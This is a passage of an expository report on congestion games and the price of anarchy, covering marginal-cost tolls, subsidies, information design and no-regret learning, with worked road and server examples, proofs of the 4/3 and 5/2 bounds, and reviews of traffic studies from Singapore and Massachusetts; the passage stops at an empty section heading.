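# Steering self-interested agents toward efficient outcomes: taxes, subsidies, information and their limits

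## What the designer can change and what the agents still decide

Drivers on a road network, computers sending data over shared lines and firms in a supply chain mostly make their own choices. Each picks what suits it best, and together the choices often leave everyone worse off than some other combination would. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can measure that loss. Economists and computer scientists have also developed ways to reduce it by taxing some actions, subsidising others, promising payments or supplying information, while each party still makes its own choice. This report uses *designer* for whoever applies these measures, known in the literature as a planner, principal, mediator or sender. An *agent* is any person, firm, computer program or other party that makes one of the choices.

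### Two roads

A large number of drivers travel from one town to another, and each can take one of two roads. Road A is long and wide and takes one hour no matter how many drivers use it. Road B is short and narrow and takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. Road B takes six minutes if a tenth of the drivers use it and an hour if all of them do.

Suppose the drivers care only about their own time. B never takes longer than A, and it is quicker whenever anyone is still on A. So drivers keep switching to B until x = 1, when everyone spends an hour on the road and the total travel time is 1.

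For any other split, a share x spends x hours each and the remaining 1 − x spend an hour each, so the total is

C(x) = x·x + (1 − x)·1 = x² − x + 1.

The average journey time is lowest at x = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour (Sakos, 2025, *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy*). Half the drivers now take 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, so the average falls from 60 minutes to 45 and nobody's journey gets longer. But the even split does not last, because every driver on A could halve their journey time by switching roads.

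Suppose 900 of 1,000 drivers are on B, and one more is thinking of leaving A. She would save about six minutes. She would also slow each of the 900 by 3.6 seconds, which nobody would notice but which adds up to 54 minutes. In general, when a fraction x of the drivers is on B, a driver who switches to B saves 1 − x hours and delays the others by a total of x hours. Beyond x = 1/2, where the two are equal, each further switch does more harm than good. The driver weighs only her own saving and ignores the delay to others, which is an *externality*, a harm or benefit to others that an agent does not count when making a choice. A toll on B could make her take that delay into account.

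The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou gave a version of this example, with two roads and some carts but without these numbers, in the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* in 1920. Economists now commonly credit him with inventing the congestion charge, but according to McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, he wanted to show that competitive industries with diminishing returns produce too much. Frank Knight replied in 1924 that a private owner of the crowded road would charge the efficient price without any tax, and Pigou dropped the roads from later editions. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s to study traffic. The designer need not be a government, since in Knight's version it is a business that charges for using the road.

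### Definitions

A *game* consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and what every possible outcome costs each of them. The notation here roughly follows Balcan, Pozzi and Sharma (2024), in *Subsidy Design for Better Social Outcomes*. Number the agents 1 to n. Agent i picks an *action* aᵢ, such as a road, and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) records everybody's picks. Agent i's *cost* cᵢ(a) is what it wants to keep low, and it depends on the whole of a, not just on aᵢ. The *social cost* is the sum of all the agents' costs,

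SC(a) = c₁(a) + c₂(a) + … + cₙ(a),

leaving out money that only changes hands. (Some papers use payoffs, which agents want to be high, in place of costs. That flips the signs and little else.)

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no agent gains by changing its own action alone. For every agent i and every other action b open to it,

cᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≤ cᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ),

where a₋ᵢ means the actions of everyone except i. All drivers on B is a Nash equilibrium. As a group they could do better, but no single driver can get there by moving.

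In a *congestion game*, agents choose resources, such as roads or servers, whose cost depends on how many use them. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games*, write an agent's cost as the sum over the resources it uses:

cᵢ(a) = Σ ℓₑ(nₑ), over every resource e in aᵢ,

where nₑ is the number of agents on resource e and ℓₑ gives the cost at that number. A route across a city is a bundle of resources, one for each stretch of road.

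The game is *atomic* if each agent's choice changes the congestion and *non-atomic* if each agent is too small to affect the total. Non-atomic games use shares of traffic instead of head-counts. If fₑ is the share on resource e, the social cost is Σ fₑ·ℓₑ(fₑ) over all resources. Traffic is in equilibrium when no route in use has a higher cost than an alternative. Transport researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium.

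The distinction changes the answer on the two roads. In a version with four cars, A takes 4 units of time and B takes as many units as there are cars on it. This is a small case of the n-car game that Sakos describes.

| Cars on B | Cars on A | Total time | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 16 | Yes: a car that left for A would still take 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | Yes: the car on A would take 4 on B as well |
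| 2 | 2 | 12 | No: a car on A could cut its time from 4 to 3 |

The same four drivers, with the same aims, can settle at 16 or at 13, and the best total of 12 is not stable. With more than one equilibrium, a single measure of the loss no longer does the job, so the literature uses two:

price of anarchy = social cost at the worst equilibrium ÷ lowest possible social cost

price of stability = social cost at the best equilibrium ÷ lowest possible social cost

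For the four cars, the *price of anarchy* is 16/12, or 4/3, and the *price of stability* is 13/12. The first measures how badly selfish choices can turn out, and the second measures how much is lost by requiring an outcome that nobody wants to leave. In the original non-atomic version both equal 4/3, because all equilibria of a non-atomic congestion game have the same social cost when the cost functions are continuous and never fall as traffic grows.

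The two ratios can differ greatly. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, give an example with k users who need the same connection. One link costs 1 in total, the other costs k, and the users of a link split its cost equally. If everyone is on the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who switched alone to the cheap link would also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to move, and the group spends k times what it needs to. If everyone is on the cheap link, each pays 1/k and nobody wants to leave. The price of anarchy is therefore k and the price of stability is 1. This is much more hopeful for a designer than the example of two roads with many drivers, because a good stable outcome already exists and the agents only have to reach it.

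All of this assumes that agents find an equilibrium in the first place, which is a lot to ask. In his review of the subject, Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that, under standard assumptions about computation, no algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium in every two-player game in reasonable time, and he argues that people cannot do so either. A weaker assumption is that agents learn from experience. An agent's *regret* after T rounds is

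Regret = (1/T) × [total cost it paid − total cost of the best single action in hindsight].

A *no-regret learner* is an agent that, in the long run, does at least as well on average as the best single action in hindsight. If a driver spends 80 hours on the road over 100 mornings, and would have spent 70 by taking route B every day, her regret is a tenth of an hour per morning.

This standard is easy to meet. One method, exponential weights, picks actions at random and shifts the odds toward those that have done well so far. With k actions and costs between 0 and 1, its expected regret is at most 2√(ln k / T). For two roads and 1,000 mornings, that is at most about three minutes a morning, regardless of traffic. The randomness is necessary. Hartline proves that for any deterministic method there is a sequence of costs on which regret never shrinks. Learning does not solve the two-road problem,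 though, because no-regret play in non-atomic routing games moves, on average, toward the Wardrop equilibrium, where everyone here takes B.

### The instruments

Taxes and subsidies change what an action costs the agent who takes it. If road e carries a charge τₑ, drivers compare routes by time plus charge, Σ (ℓₑ + τₑ). *The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) defines a toll as a charge that is never negative and a subsidy as one that is never positive. The charge can be flat or vary with traffic. Adding time to money requires an exchange rate. Agents differ in their *price sensitivity*, which is how strongly they weigh money against other concerns, such as time, so a toll that makes one driver switch routes may not make another switch.

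A payment can also depend on what the other agents do. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) considers two agents choosing between a fast and a slow service provider, each of which works at half speed if both agents pick it. To get the agents to choose different providers, the designer promises the first agent a bonus only if both choose the fast one, and the second agent a bonus only if both choose the slow one. If the bonuses are large enough, the first agent does better with the fast provider and the second with the slow one, whatever the other agent does. They therefore choose different providers, and the designer owes neither bonus.

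The remaining instrument is information or advice. In Bergemann and Morris's survey *Information Design* (2019), the designer cannot change the outcomes or force anyone to act, but it can commit in advance to a *signalling scheme*, a rule that fixes what it will tell the agents in each state of the world. If the designer can also count on the agents settling on the equilibrium it prefers, it loses nothing by sending only recommended actions, so long as each agent does best by following its recommendation. Bergemann and Morris call this condition obedience, and it rules out some advice. If the designer advises half of the many drivers to take A, each of them will notice that B takes half an hour and ignore the advice. But if it advises one particular car out of four to take A, the driver gains nothing by disobeying, and the total is 13 instead of 16. When agents are uncertain about something,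 such as whether roadworks have slowed A today, the designer can influence them further by choosing how much to reveal.

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a designer who watches a game over many rounds and uses both advice and payments to move the players to a chosen outcome as they learn. This is called *steering*.

### A designer who cannot give orders

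A system "without a central controller" still has a designer in charge, who has a goal and often has money. The designer cannot choose the agents' actions or change what they want. Drivers, for example, still take whichever road is best for them after taking into account any toll, subsidy or new information.

A designer who could command drivers would solve the two-road problem by sending half of them each way. Ferguson and colleagues note that finding the best routes is straightforward for a designer with full control, and that problems arise when users choose their own.

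The designer at the other end writes the rules from scratch. An auctioneer, for instance, decides what counts as a bid, who wins and what the winner pays. The study of how to write such rules is called *mechanism design*, and it takes the agents' information as fixed. In the slides for a 2016 talk, *Static Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris distinguish it from their own subject, information design, which takes the rules as fixed and designs the information. Taxes and subsidies fall somewhere between, because they change the costs but not the roads or the list of possible routes.

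Monderer and Tennenholtz give their designer the least power. It cannot create a new game, forbid an action, enforce behaviour or charge anyone. Their examples are a network manager who cannot change the communication protocol and a broker who cannot change the rules of somebody else's auction. Such a designer can influence the agents only by promising payments, which they trust it to make. A road authority that can collect tolls has considerably more power, and the broker cannot use a result that requires tolls.

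### What a guarantee has to specify

A typical result in this field is that some intervention keeps social cost within a certain factor of the lowest possible. How useful such a result is depends on which games it covers, what behaviour it assumes, what the designer has to know and who pays.

The family of games matters because authors usually state the price of anarchy as the worst case over a whole family, and a result for one family may fail for a similar one. Paccagnan and colleagues show that a toll rule optimal in non-atomic games can give a worse price of anarchy in atomic games than no toll.

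A guarantee covers more cases when it assumes less about how agents behave. For example, a bound that holds for every group of no-regret learners also holds at every Nash equilibrium, since an agent at equilibrium has no regret. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume only that agents avoid dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

In practice, the designer is often limited by a lack of knowledge. A toll that uses global information might depend on the travel times of every road and on where each driver starts and finishes. A *local toll* depends only on the cost function of the road where it is charged, so it needs no revision when a driver changes destination or another road closes. The designer may also have to guess how sensitive the agents are to price.

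Zhang and colleagues observe that a designer with unlimited money can buy any outcome, so a result about payments is meaningful only if it comes with a budget. Balcan and colleagues add the subsidy back to the agents' reduced costs when they compute the price of anarchy, so a designer can't improve the ratio just by handing out money. Another common condition is *budget balance*, which requires the payments among agents and designer to sum to zero, so that no outside money is needed and none is left over. A second is *individual rationality*, which requires that no agent be worse off for taking part. In the two-road example, drivers can save at most a quarter of an hour each, so toll booths, staff and software are worthwhile only if they cost less than that time is worth.

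## Estimating how much selfish behaviour costs

Whether a toll is worth its booths and staff depends on how much it could save. If the social cost at equilibrium is ρ times the lowest possible, moving agents to the best outcome would cut that cost by a fraction 1 − 1/ρ. On the two roads with many drivers, ρ is 4/3, so a perfect toll saves a quarter of the travel time. If ρ were 1.01, it would save about 1%, and collecting the toll could easily cost more than the saved time is worth. Researchers have proved upper limits on ρ for whole families of games and have tried to estimate it for particular cities.

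### Worst-case bounds

The two roads are the worst case when there are many small agents and costs are *affine*, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the traffic. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the price of anarchy is then at most 4/3 on every network, with any number of origins and destinations, as Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues recount in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?* (2017).

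Selfish routing wastes more time when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. Suppose road B takes xᵈ hours instead of x. Everyone still ends up on B and spends an hour there, but the total travel time, xᵈ⁺¹ + 1 − x, is now lowest at x = (d + 1)^(−1/d). For d = 4, that puts 67% of drivers on B, where the journey drops from an hour to 12 minutes. The average over both roads is 28 minutes, so the ratio of selfish to optimal travel time is 2.15. When d is large, diverting a small share of drivers makes B nearly instant for the rest, so the ratio grows without limit as d increases, roughly in proportion to d/log d. No non-atomic network has a higher ratio if its travel times are polynomials of degree at most d with non-negative coefficients. The case d = 4 matters in practice because the US Bureau of Public Roads formula, a standard model of travel time, has the form a + bx⁴.

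The bounds for atomic games are far higher. The non-atomic figures below come from *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (Benita, Bilò and colleagues, 2020), and the atomic ones from Paccagnan and colleagues.

| Highest degree of the cost functions | Non-atomic | Atomic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 9.58 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 41.54 |
| 4 | 2.15 | 267.64 |

An example with three companies and six servers shows how a few agents can do so badly. Each server takes one second per user, and a company's total time is the sum of the times on the servers it uses. Each company can run its job on two servers or spread it over three others.

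| Company | Compact | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1, G1 | H2, H3, G2 |
| 2 | H2, G2 | H1, H3, G3 |
| 3 | H3, G3 | H1, H2, G1 |

If all three choose the compact version, every server has one user, each company pays 2 and the total is 6. If all three spread out, each H server has two users and each G server has one, so each company pays 5 and the total is 15. If company 1 alone switched back to H1 and G1, it would share H1 with two others and G1 with one, and would still pay 3 + 2 = 5. Spreading out is therefore an equilibrium, and its total is 5/2 times the optimum. Roughgarden (2009), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, builds his worst cases for atomic congestion games on the same pattern, with a good equilibrium in which each agent uses few resources and a bad one in which the agents crowd all of them.

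The non-atomic figures are probably the right ones for a city with 100,000 cars, even though it is technically an atomic game too. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Feldman and others that the price of anarchy in an atomic game approaches its non-atomic value as the number of players grows. The atomic figures are more relevant to a handful of shippers or data centres.

### The proof of 5/2

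No atomic congestion game with affine costs has a higher ratio of equilibrium cost to lowest possible cost than the three-company example. Two groups proved this independently in 2005, and the proof here follows Roughgarden's version. Let a be an equilibrium and a* an outcome with the lowest social cost. Resource e has nₑ users in a and nₑ* users in a*. When it has n users, each incurs a cost of pₑn + qₑ, where pₑ and qₑ are nonnegative constants.

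At an equilibrium, agent i gains nothing by switching alone to aᵢ*, the action it takes in the best outcome. Adding this condition up over all agents gives

SC(a) ≤ Σ cᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ).

An agent who made that switch would find at most nₑ + 1 users on resource e, counting itself, and exactly nₑ* agents have e in their part of a*. The right-hand side is therefore at most

Σ nₑ*·[pₑ(nₑ + 1) + qₑ], over every resource e.

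This mixes the two outcomes together, and the next step pulls them apart. For all whole numbers y and z that are not negative,

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

To check it, multiply by 3 and move everything to one side. For y = 1 what remains is (z − 1)(z − 2), which is negative only between 1 and 2, where there are no whole numbers. Other values of y cause no trouble. Setting y = nₑ* and z = nₑ on every resource and adding up gives

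Σ cᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≤ (5/3)·SC(a*) + (1/3)·SC(a).

The constants qₑ only make the inequality easier to satisfy. At an equilibrium the left-hand side is at least SC(a). Subtracting a third of SC(a) from both sides leaves (2/3)·SC(a) ≤ (5/3)·SC(a*), so SC(a) ≤ (5/2)·SC(a*).

For the three companies, y is 1 on every server, and z is 2 on the H servers and 1 on the G servers. The two sides of the whole-number inequality are equal at these values, so the example reaches the bound.

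Roughgarden calls a game *(λ, μ)-smooth* if the last inequality, with λ and μ in place of 5/3 and 1/3, holds for every pair of outcomes. The same rearrangement then bounds the price of anarchy by λ/(1 − μ). According to *Learning in Games* (2016), non-atomic games with affine costs are (1, 1/4)-smooth, which again gives a bound of 4/3.

### Agents who are still learning

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to show that no agent would gain by switching to aᵢ*. The smoothness inequality holds for every outcome, including those in which agents choose badly. So the proof still works if we replace the equilibrium condition with the weaker condition that agents have low regret.

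Let δᵢ be what agent i would have saved in a given round by playing aᵢ* instead (it is negative if the switch would have hurt). The same steps as before give, for that round,

SC(a) ≤ (5/2)·SC(a*) + (3/2)·Σ δᵢ.

Since aᵢ* is a single fixed action, the average of δᵢ over all rounds cannot exceed agent i's regret. If every agent's regret shrinks to zero, the average social cost ends up at no more than 5/2 times the lowest possible, even if play never settles down. Roughgarden also proves that, for atomic congestion games with any given set of cost functions, a smoothness argument always gives the best possible worst-case bound. All the atomic figures in the table therefore also apply to no-regret learners.

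The guarantee applies to the average over rounds, and a single round can be much worse. Suppose ten agents share ten servers, again with a cost equal to the number of users. In 999 rounds out of 1,000 they spread out and the total cost is 10, the optimum. In the remaining round they all choose the same server and the total is 100. No agent's regret exceeds 0.009, and the average total is 10.09. One such bad round may be tolerable for commuters but probably not for an ambulance service.

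Real agents may also settle for a choice slightly worse than their best one. Roughgarden (2015), the longer journal version of the paper, extends the bound to this case. If no agent could cut its cost by a factor of more than 1.1 by switching, the bound for affine atomic games rises from 2.5 to about 2.9.

If every agent picks one resource from the same list and costs are affine, equilibria without randomisation cost at most 4/3 of the optimum, which is exactly the ratio the four cars reached. Roughgarden points out that no smoothness proof can give this bound, because the bound fails once agents randomise. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) describes a limitation that matters more to a designer. The method does not apply if the agents' own costs ever add up to less than the social cost, and its bound is loose if they always add up to more. Subsidies and tolls create these gaps, since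 a subsidised driver bears less than the full cost of a trip and a tolled driver bears more.

### How the ratio changes with traffic

The worst-case bounds allow for any amount of traffic, but a real road has a particular amount. The results below are for the original two roads, with B taking an hour when 1,000 drivers use it.

| Drivers | Total hours at equilibrium | Lowest possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
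| 500 | 250 | 250 | 1 |
| 750 | 562.5 | 500 | 1.125 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 750 | 1.333 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,750 | 1.143 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,750 | 1.026 |

The ratio peaks at 1,000 drivers, just as road A becomes worth using. More generally, Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) prove in *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* that, with affine costs and a single origin and destination, the ratio can reach its maximum only at a traffic level where the set of quickest routes changes. A large network can have many such levels, so the ratio may rise and fall several times as traffic grows.

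Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy tends to 1 in both very light and very heavy traffic for every non-atomic network with polynomial costs, as long as each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of total traffic. For other cost functions, they require a benchmark function c that grows steadily, meaning that c(tx)/c(t) approaches a finite, non-zero limit as t goes to zero (for light traffic) or to infinity (for heavy traffic). Every road's cost, divided by c, must also approach a limit, which may be zero or infinite. Finally, when the lowest-cost route is taken for each origin-destination pair, the highest of these route costs must stay roughly proportional to c in the limit.

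Without steady growth, the result can fail. Their counterexample has three parallel roads with costs xᵈ(1 + ½ sin(log x)), xᵈ and xᵈ(1 + ½ cos(log x)). All three are smooth and increasing, but the ratio oscillates between two values above 1, however light or heavy the traffic.

In heavy traffic, the ratio can approach 1 even though drivers waste as much time as before. In the table, they waste 250 hours at every level from 1,000 drivers up, and the ratio falls only because total travel time grows.

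Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues also calculated the ratio for a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, using the Bureau of Public Roads formula. The ratio is 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the city's median traffic of about 360,000 trips an hour, it is roughly 1.005, so perfect routing would save about half a percent of travel time. These results rely on assumed cost functions, and nobody checked them against what drivers there do.

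### Estimates from recorded journeys

In a national science project in Singapore, tens of thousands of students carried sensors that logged their position every 13 seconds using nearby Wi-Fi hotspots. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, extracted 32,588 morning trips to school by 15,875 students from the 2016 data. For the trips they could match, they divided the total recorded time by the total that Google's route planner gave for the fastest journeys. The ratio was 1.11 with Google's heavy-traffic times and 1.22 with its light-traffic times.

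These figures combine cars with buses and trains. The ratio was about 1 for public transport. For cars, the mode a road toll would affect, it was 1.40 relative to heavy-traffic times and 1.94 relative to light-traffic times.

Neither of Google's totals is the lowest possible social cost. The light-traffic times come from a Sunday morning, and no planner could get everyone to school at that speed on a weekday, so 1.94 is best read as an upper bound. The heavy-traffic times show the best that one traveller could do given what everyone else was doing. In the two-road example, when everyone takes B, a route planner would give an hour as the fastest journey, so this method would return a ratio of 1 when the true ratio is 4/3. Singapore also makes drivers buy licences that often cost more than the car, so the data already reflect intervention.

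The same data allow a rough test of whether travellers are at an equilibrium. Monnot and colleagues compared students who left the same neighbourhood for the same school at about the same time and by the same mode of transport. The median student took 4 minutes 40 seconds longer than the fastest in the group, excluding the fastest students themselves and the most extreme 5%. Yet about 94% of students who kept to one mode of transport took the same route every day, which suggests that they had settled into habits, though often not on the quickest route.

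Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, calculated a social optimum for highways in eastern Massachusetts. They had road capacities and the average speed on more than 13,000 stretches of road for every minute of 2012, and they used a traffic model to turn speeds into vehicle flows. Cost functions can't be observed directly, so they inferred one from the flows. They first made a rough estimate of how many people wanted to travel between each pair of places. Then they assumed that traffic was in Wardrop equilibrium and looked for the cost function that brought the observed flows closest to that equilibrium. They used this function to adjust their travel estimates to fit the flows, and then computed the routing that would minimise total travel time.

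For evening peaks in April 2012, the ratio averaged about 1.5 on each of three versions of the network, with 24, 74 and 258 links. If that is right, ideal routing would save a third of the travel time, much more than in the Sioux Falls model. But on the 74-link version the ratio was close to 1 on some days and above 2.2 on others, and these daily values had no obvious correlation with those for the 258-link version, which contains the same roads. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues put this down to the extra routes in the larger network. Even so, a designer would get different answers for the same evening depending on how much of the map the model included. The equilibrium assumption is another weak point, because if drivers were not on their quickest routes, as many of the Singapore students were not, the difference would be wrongly attributed to the roads. Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues also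 warn of unavoidable inaccuracies in the data and modelling.

Later work on Singapore used journey data to tighten the worst-case bound instead. In the two-road example, B takes no time when empty, so A is infinitely longer, and few real commuters face such a choice. Benita and colleagues found that close to 80% of the commuters they tracked used routes less than twice as long as the shortest one, measured by travel time on empty roads. If every driver ignores routes more than twice as long as the shortest, the bound for costs of degree 4 falls from 2.15 to 1.70, and to 1.37 if the alternative routes never cross. Even these lower figures are not strict guarantees for Singapore, because about a fifth of the commuters did use longer routes.

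### What the ratio leaves out

Social cost gives every driver's time equal weight. In the two-road example, the half of drivers who stay on B get the whole gain from the even split. On other networks, some drivers end up worse off. In the Massachusetts calculation, the best routing lowered the total travel cost in most zones but not all, and it made some roads more congested.

Adding up costs also requires deciding how to compare them between people. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) examines this in a model of Zurich with 525 road links and 14,178 trips taken from a simulation calibrated to population data. Even without tolls, the ratio depends on how comparable the costs of different groups are assumed to be, so two analysts with the same traffic data could disagree about how inefficient the city's traffic is.

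The estimates above also take the number of trips as given. If a toll cut the average journey on the two roads from 60 minutes to 45, some people would start making the trip because it was faster, and others would stop because of the charge. Total travel time is then a poor guide, since a toll high enough to keep everyone at home would reduce it to zero. The designer has to put a value on the trips and estimate how demand responds to price, which neither the Singapore study nor the Massachusetts one does.

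Finally, the price of anarchy is calculated from the worst equilibrium, and agents may do better. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) cites simulations of the Braess network, a small road network in which opening a free shortcut makes everyone's journey longer. Simulated drivers that learned by trial and error did significantly better there than the equilibrium predicts. Even when agents are stuck in a bad equilibrium, a high ratio may exaggerate how much intervention they need. The three companies waste 9 of the 15 units they spend, but the compact outcome is also an equilibrium, so they would only need to switch together once.

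## Setting taxes for many small agents and for a few large ones

Unlike the three companies, the drivers on the two roads have no better equilibrium to switch to. A designer who wants half of them on each road has to change the cost of using the roads.

### The marginal-cost toll

If x is the traffic on a road and ℓ(x) the travel time, the drivers on it spend x·ℓ(x) in total. A little more traffic raises that total at the rate

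ℓ(x) + x·ℓ′(x),

where ℓ′ is the slope of ℓ. The first term is the newcomer's own travel time. The second is the delay to everyone already on the road, which is the externality. The *marginal-cost toll* charges the newcomer for it:

τ(x) = x·ℓ′(x).

This works because, in the routing with the lowest total time, moving a few drivers from one route to another can't lower the total. The sum of ℓ + x·ℓ′ over the roads of a route in use is therefore no higher than for any alternative route. With the toll in place, that sum is a driver's travel time plus tolls. No driver can lower it by switching routes, so the best routing is a Wardrop equilibrium.

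The converse also holds if x·ℓ(x) is convex, meaning that each extra bit of traffic adds at least as much to the total as the one before. A routing that no small shift can improve is then the best one overall, so every equilibrium under the toll has the lowest possible social cost and the price of anarchy falls to 1. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) states that a routing is the best one in a network if and only if it is an equilibrium of the same network with ℓ + x·ℓ′ in place of ℓ.

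Road A's travel time never changes, so its toll is zero. Road B's travel time has slope 1, so its toll is worth x hours. A driver on B now bears 2x hours in time and toll, which equals the hour on A when x = 1/2. A fixed toll worth half an hour produces the same split, since x + 1/2 also equals 1 at x = 1/2. If B takes x⁴ hours instead, the toll is 4x⁴ and a driver bears 5x⁴, which equals an hour when 67% of drivers take B, the best split. Drivers on B then pay a toll equivalent to 48 minutes for a 12-minute journey. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the toll is also four times the delay that congestion causes each driver.

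The toll also works on the Braess network, and the designer can set it for each road without looking at the rest of the map. Drivers go from S to T through V, W or both. The roads S–V and W–T each take x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using the road, while V–T and S–W always take an hour. A shortcut from V to W takes no time. Without tolls, everyone drives S–V–W–T and takes two hours. With a toll equivalent to x hours on S–V and W–T, half the drivers go through V and half through W. Each spends an hour and a half on the road and pays the equivalent of half an hour. The shortcut route would also total two hours in time and tolls, so nobody gains by taking it, and it stays open but unused.

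### What the result assumes

A designer can compute the varying toll from the road's own cost function and its current traffic. To set a fixed toll, the designer also has to work out the best traffic level in advance, which depends on how many people want to travel. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) gives an example with the two roads in which the designer expects only a quarter of the traffic and sets a toll of 1/4 on B. If all the drivers turn up, three quarters of them take B and the average journey lasts 48.75 minutes instead of 45.

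That is still much better than an hour. The total C(x) can be written as 3/4 + (x − 1/2)², so a split that is slightly off adds only the square of the error. Misjudging the cost function can also do little harm. If the designer overestimates B's slope by half and charges 1.5x, 40% of drivers take B and the average is 45.6 minutes. On a steeper road, with a travel time of x⁴, a small error in the split adds about three times as much to the total.

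*Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) lists the conditions for the fixed version. Travel times must be differentiable, demand must be fixed, and each road's travel time must depend only on its own traffic. Queues that spill back from one junction to the next violate the last condition. The result also requires that all drivers weigh money against time in the same way and that the designer can charge the full amount given by the formula.

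With the toll in place, drivers on A travel for an hour, while drivers on B travel for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour. Everyone also travelled for an hour before the toll, so the toll alone leaves no driver better off. The whole saving, worth 15 minutes per driver, goes to the designer as revenue. Social cost falls because it excludes money that only changes hands, but drivers benefit only if the designer returns the revenue or spends it on something they value. Dividing the revenue equally among all drivers, whichever road they took, would leave each of them the equivalent of 15 minutes better off.

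If the revenue counted as a loss, no toll on B could help, because everyone's travel time and toll together amount to exactly an hour as long as anyone uses A. *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) studies this stricter measure, which includes taxes in the cost.

### The same toll with a few large agents

In an atomic game, the last of n users on a resource slows each of the n − 1 others by ℓ(n) − ℓ(n − 1). The marginal-cost toll is therefore

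τ(n) = (n − 1)·[ℓ(n) − ℓ(n − 1)].

Together with the user's own cost ℓ(n), this comes to nℓ(n) − (n − 1)ℓ(n − 1), which is how much the user's presence adds to the total. So when an agent switches, its cost including the toll changes by exactly as much as the social cost. At the best outcome no switch can lower the social cost, so no agent gains by switching, and the price of stability is 1. Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games*, prove that this toll and rescaled versions of it are the only local tolls that achieve this.

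For the four cars, the toll on B is one less than the number of cars there. With two cars on each road, a car on B bears 2 + 1 = 3, and a car that switched from A to B would bear 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 4. This even split, which gives the best total of 12 but was unstable without the toll, is now the only equilibrium.

This toll works less well in other games. Under it, an outcome is an equilibrium whenever no agent can lower the social cost by moving *alone*, so a group can get stuck in a bad outcome that only a joint move would improve. The following example has the same costs as one by Paccagnan and colleagues. There are two drivers, and each road takes as many minutes to travel as it has drivers. Driver 1 can take the direct road D1, or a detour over P1, Q1 and D2. Driver 2 can take the direct road D2, or a detour over P2, Q2 and D1.

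| Choices | Driver 1's time | Driver 2's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both go direct | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Driver 1 direct, driver 2 detours | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Both detour | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Without tolls, the drivers would not both stay on their detours, because either could cut her time from 3 to 2 by going direct. With the toll, she would also pay 1 for the minute she adds to the other driver's journey. Her time and toll would then add up to 3, the same as on the detour, so she has no reason to switch. Both drivers can therefore stay on their detours, even though their total travel time is three times the minimum.

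No atomic game with affine costs does worse than this under the marginal-cost toll. The proof is much like the one for 5/2. Let resource e have z users at equilibrium and y at the best outcome, and let each of n users incur a cost of pₑn + qₑ. With the toll, each bears pₑ(2n − 1) + qₑ. The equilibrium condition gives

Σ z·[pₑ(2z − 1) + qₑ] ≤ Σ y·[pₑ(2z + 1) + qₑ].

Adding the difference between the two sides to the social cost can only raise it, so

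SC(a) ≤ Σ pₑ·[z² + y(2z + 1) − z(2z − 1)] + qₑ·y.

For whole numbers, the expression in square brackets is at most 3y². (For y = 1, the gap is again (z − 1)(z − 2).) So SC(a) ≤ 3·SC(a*).

In the example, each driver is indifferent between the detour and the direct road. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in every game that attains the worst-case ratio under a local toll, every agent is likewise indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best outcome. They also show how to compute a bound on the ratio that depends on how strongly the agents prefer their equilibrium actions. The bound often falls as that preference grows.

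Such equilibria are fragile. If driver 1 switches to her direct road, driver 2 bears 5 on her detour, toll included, but only 1 on her direct road, so she switches too. But a designer can't rely on drivers being indifferent, because equilibria that are nearly as bad can be strict. If the P and Q roads are 5% faster, each driver bears 2.9 on her detour and would still bear 3 by leaving it. Both drivers then prefer to stay, and the total is still 2.9 times the lowest possible.

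The marginal-cost toll is still a reasonable choice for commuters, since a game with many small agents behaves much like a non-atomic one, for which the toll is exactly right. Paccagnan and Gairing (*In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, 2021) report that, under some conditions, the distance between Nash and Wardrop equilibria shrinks with the square root of the number of agents, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many agents. The distance also depends on the network, and convergence may take a very large number of agents. They also warn that a few vehicles can matter on city-centre streets with little capacity.

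### Computing the best local toll

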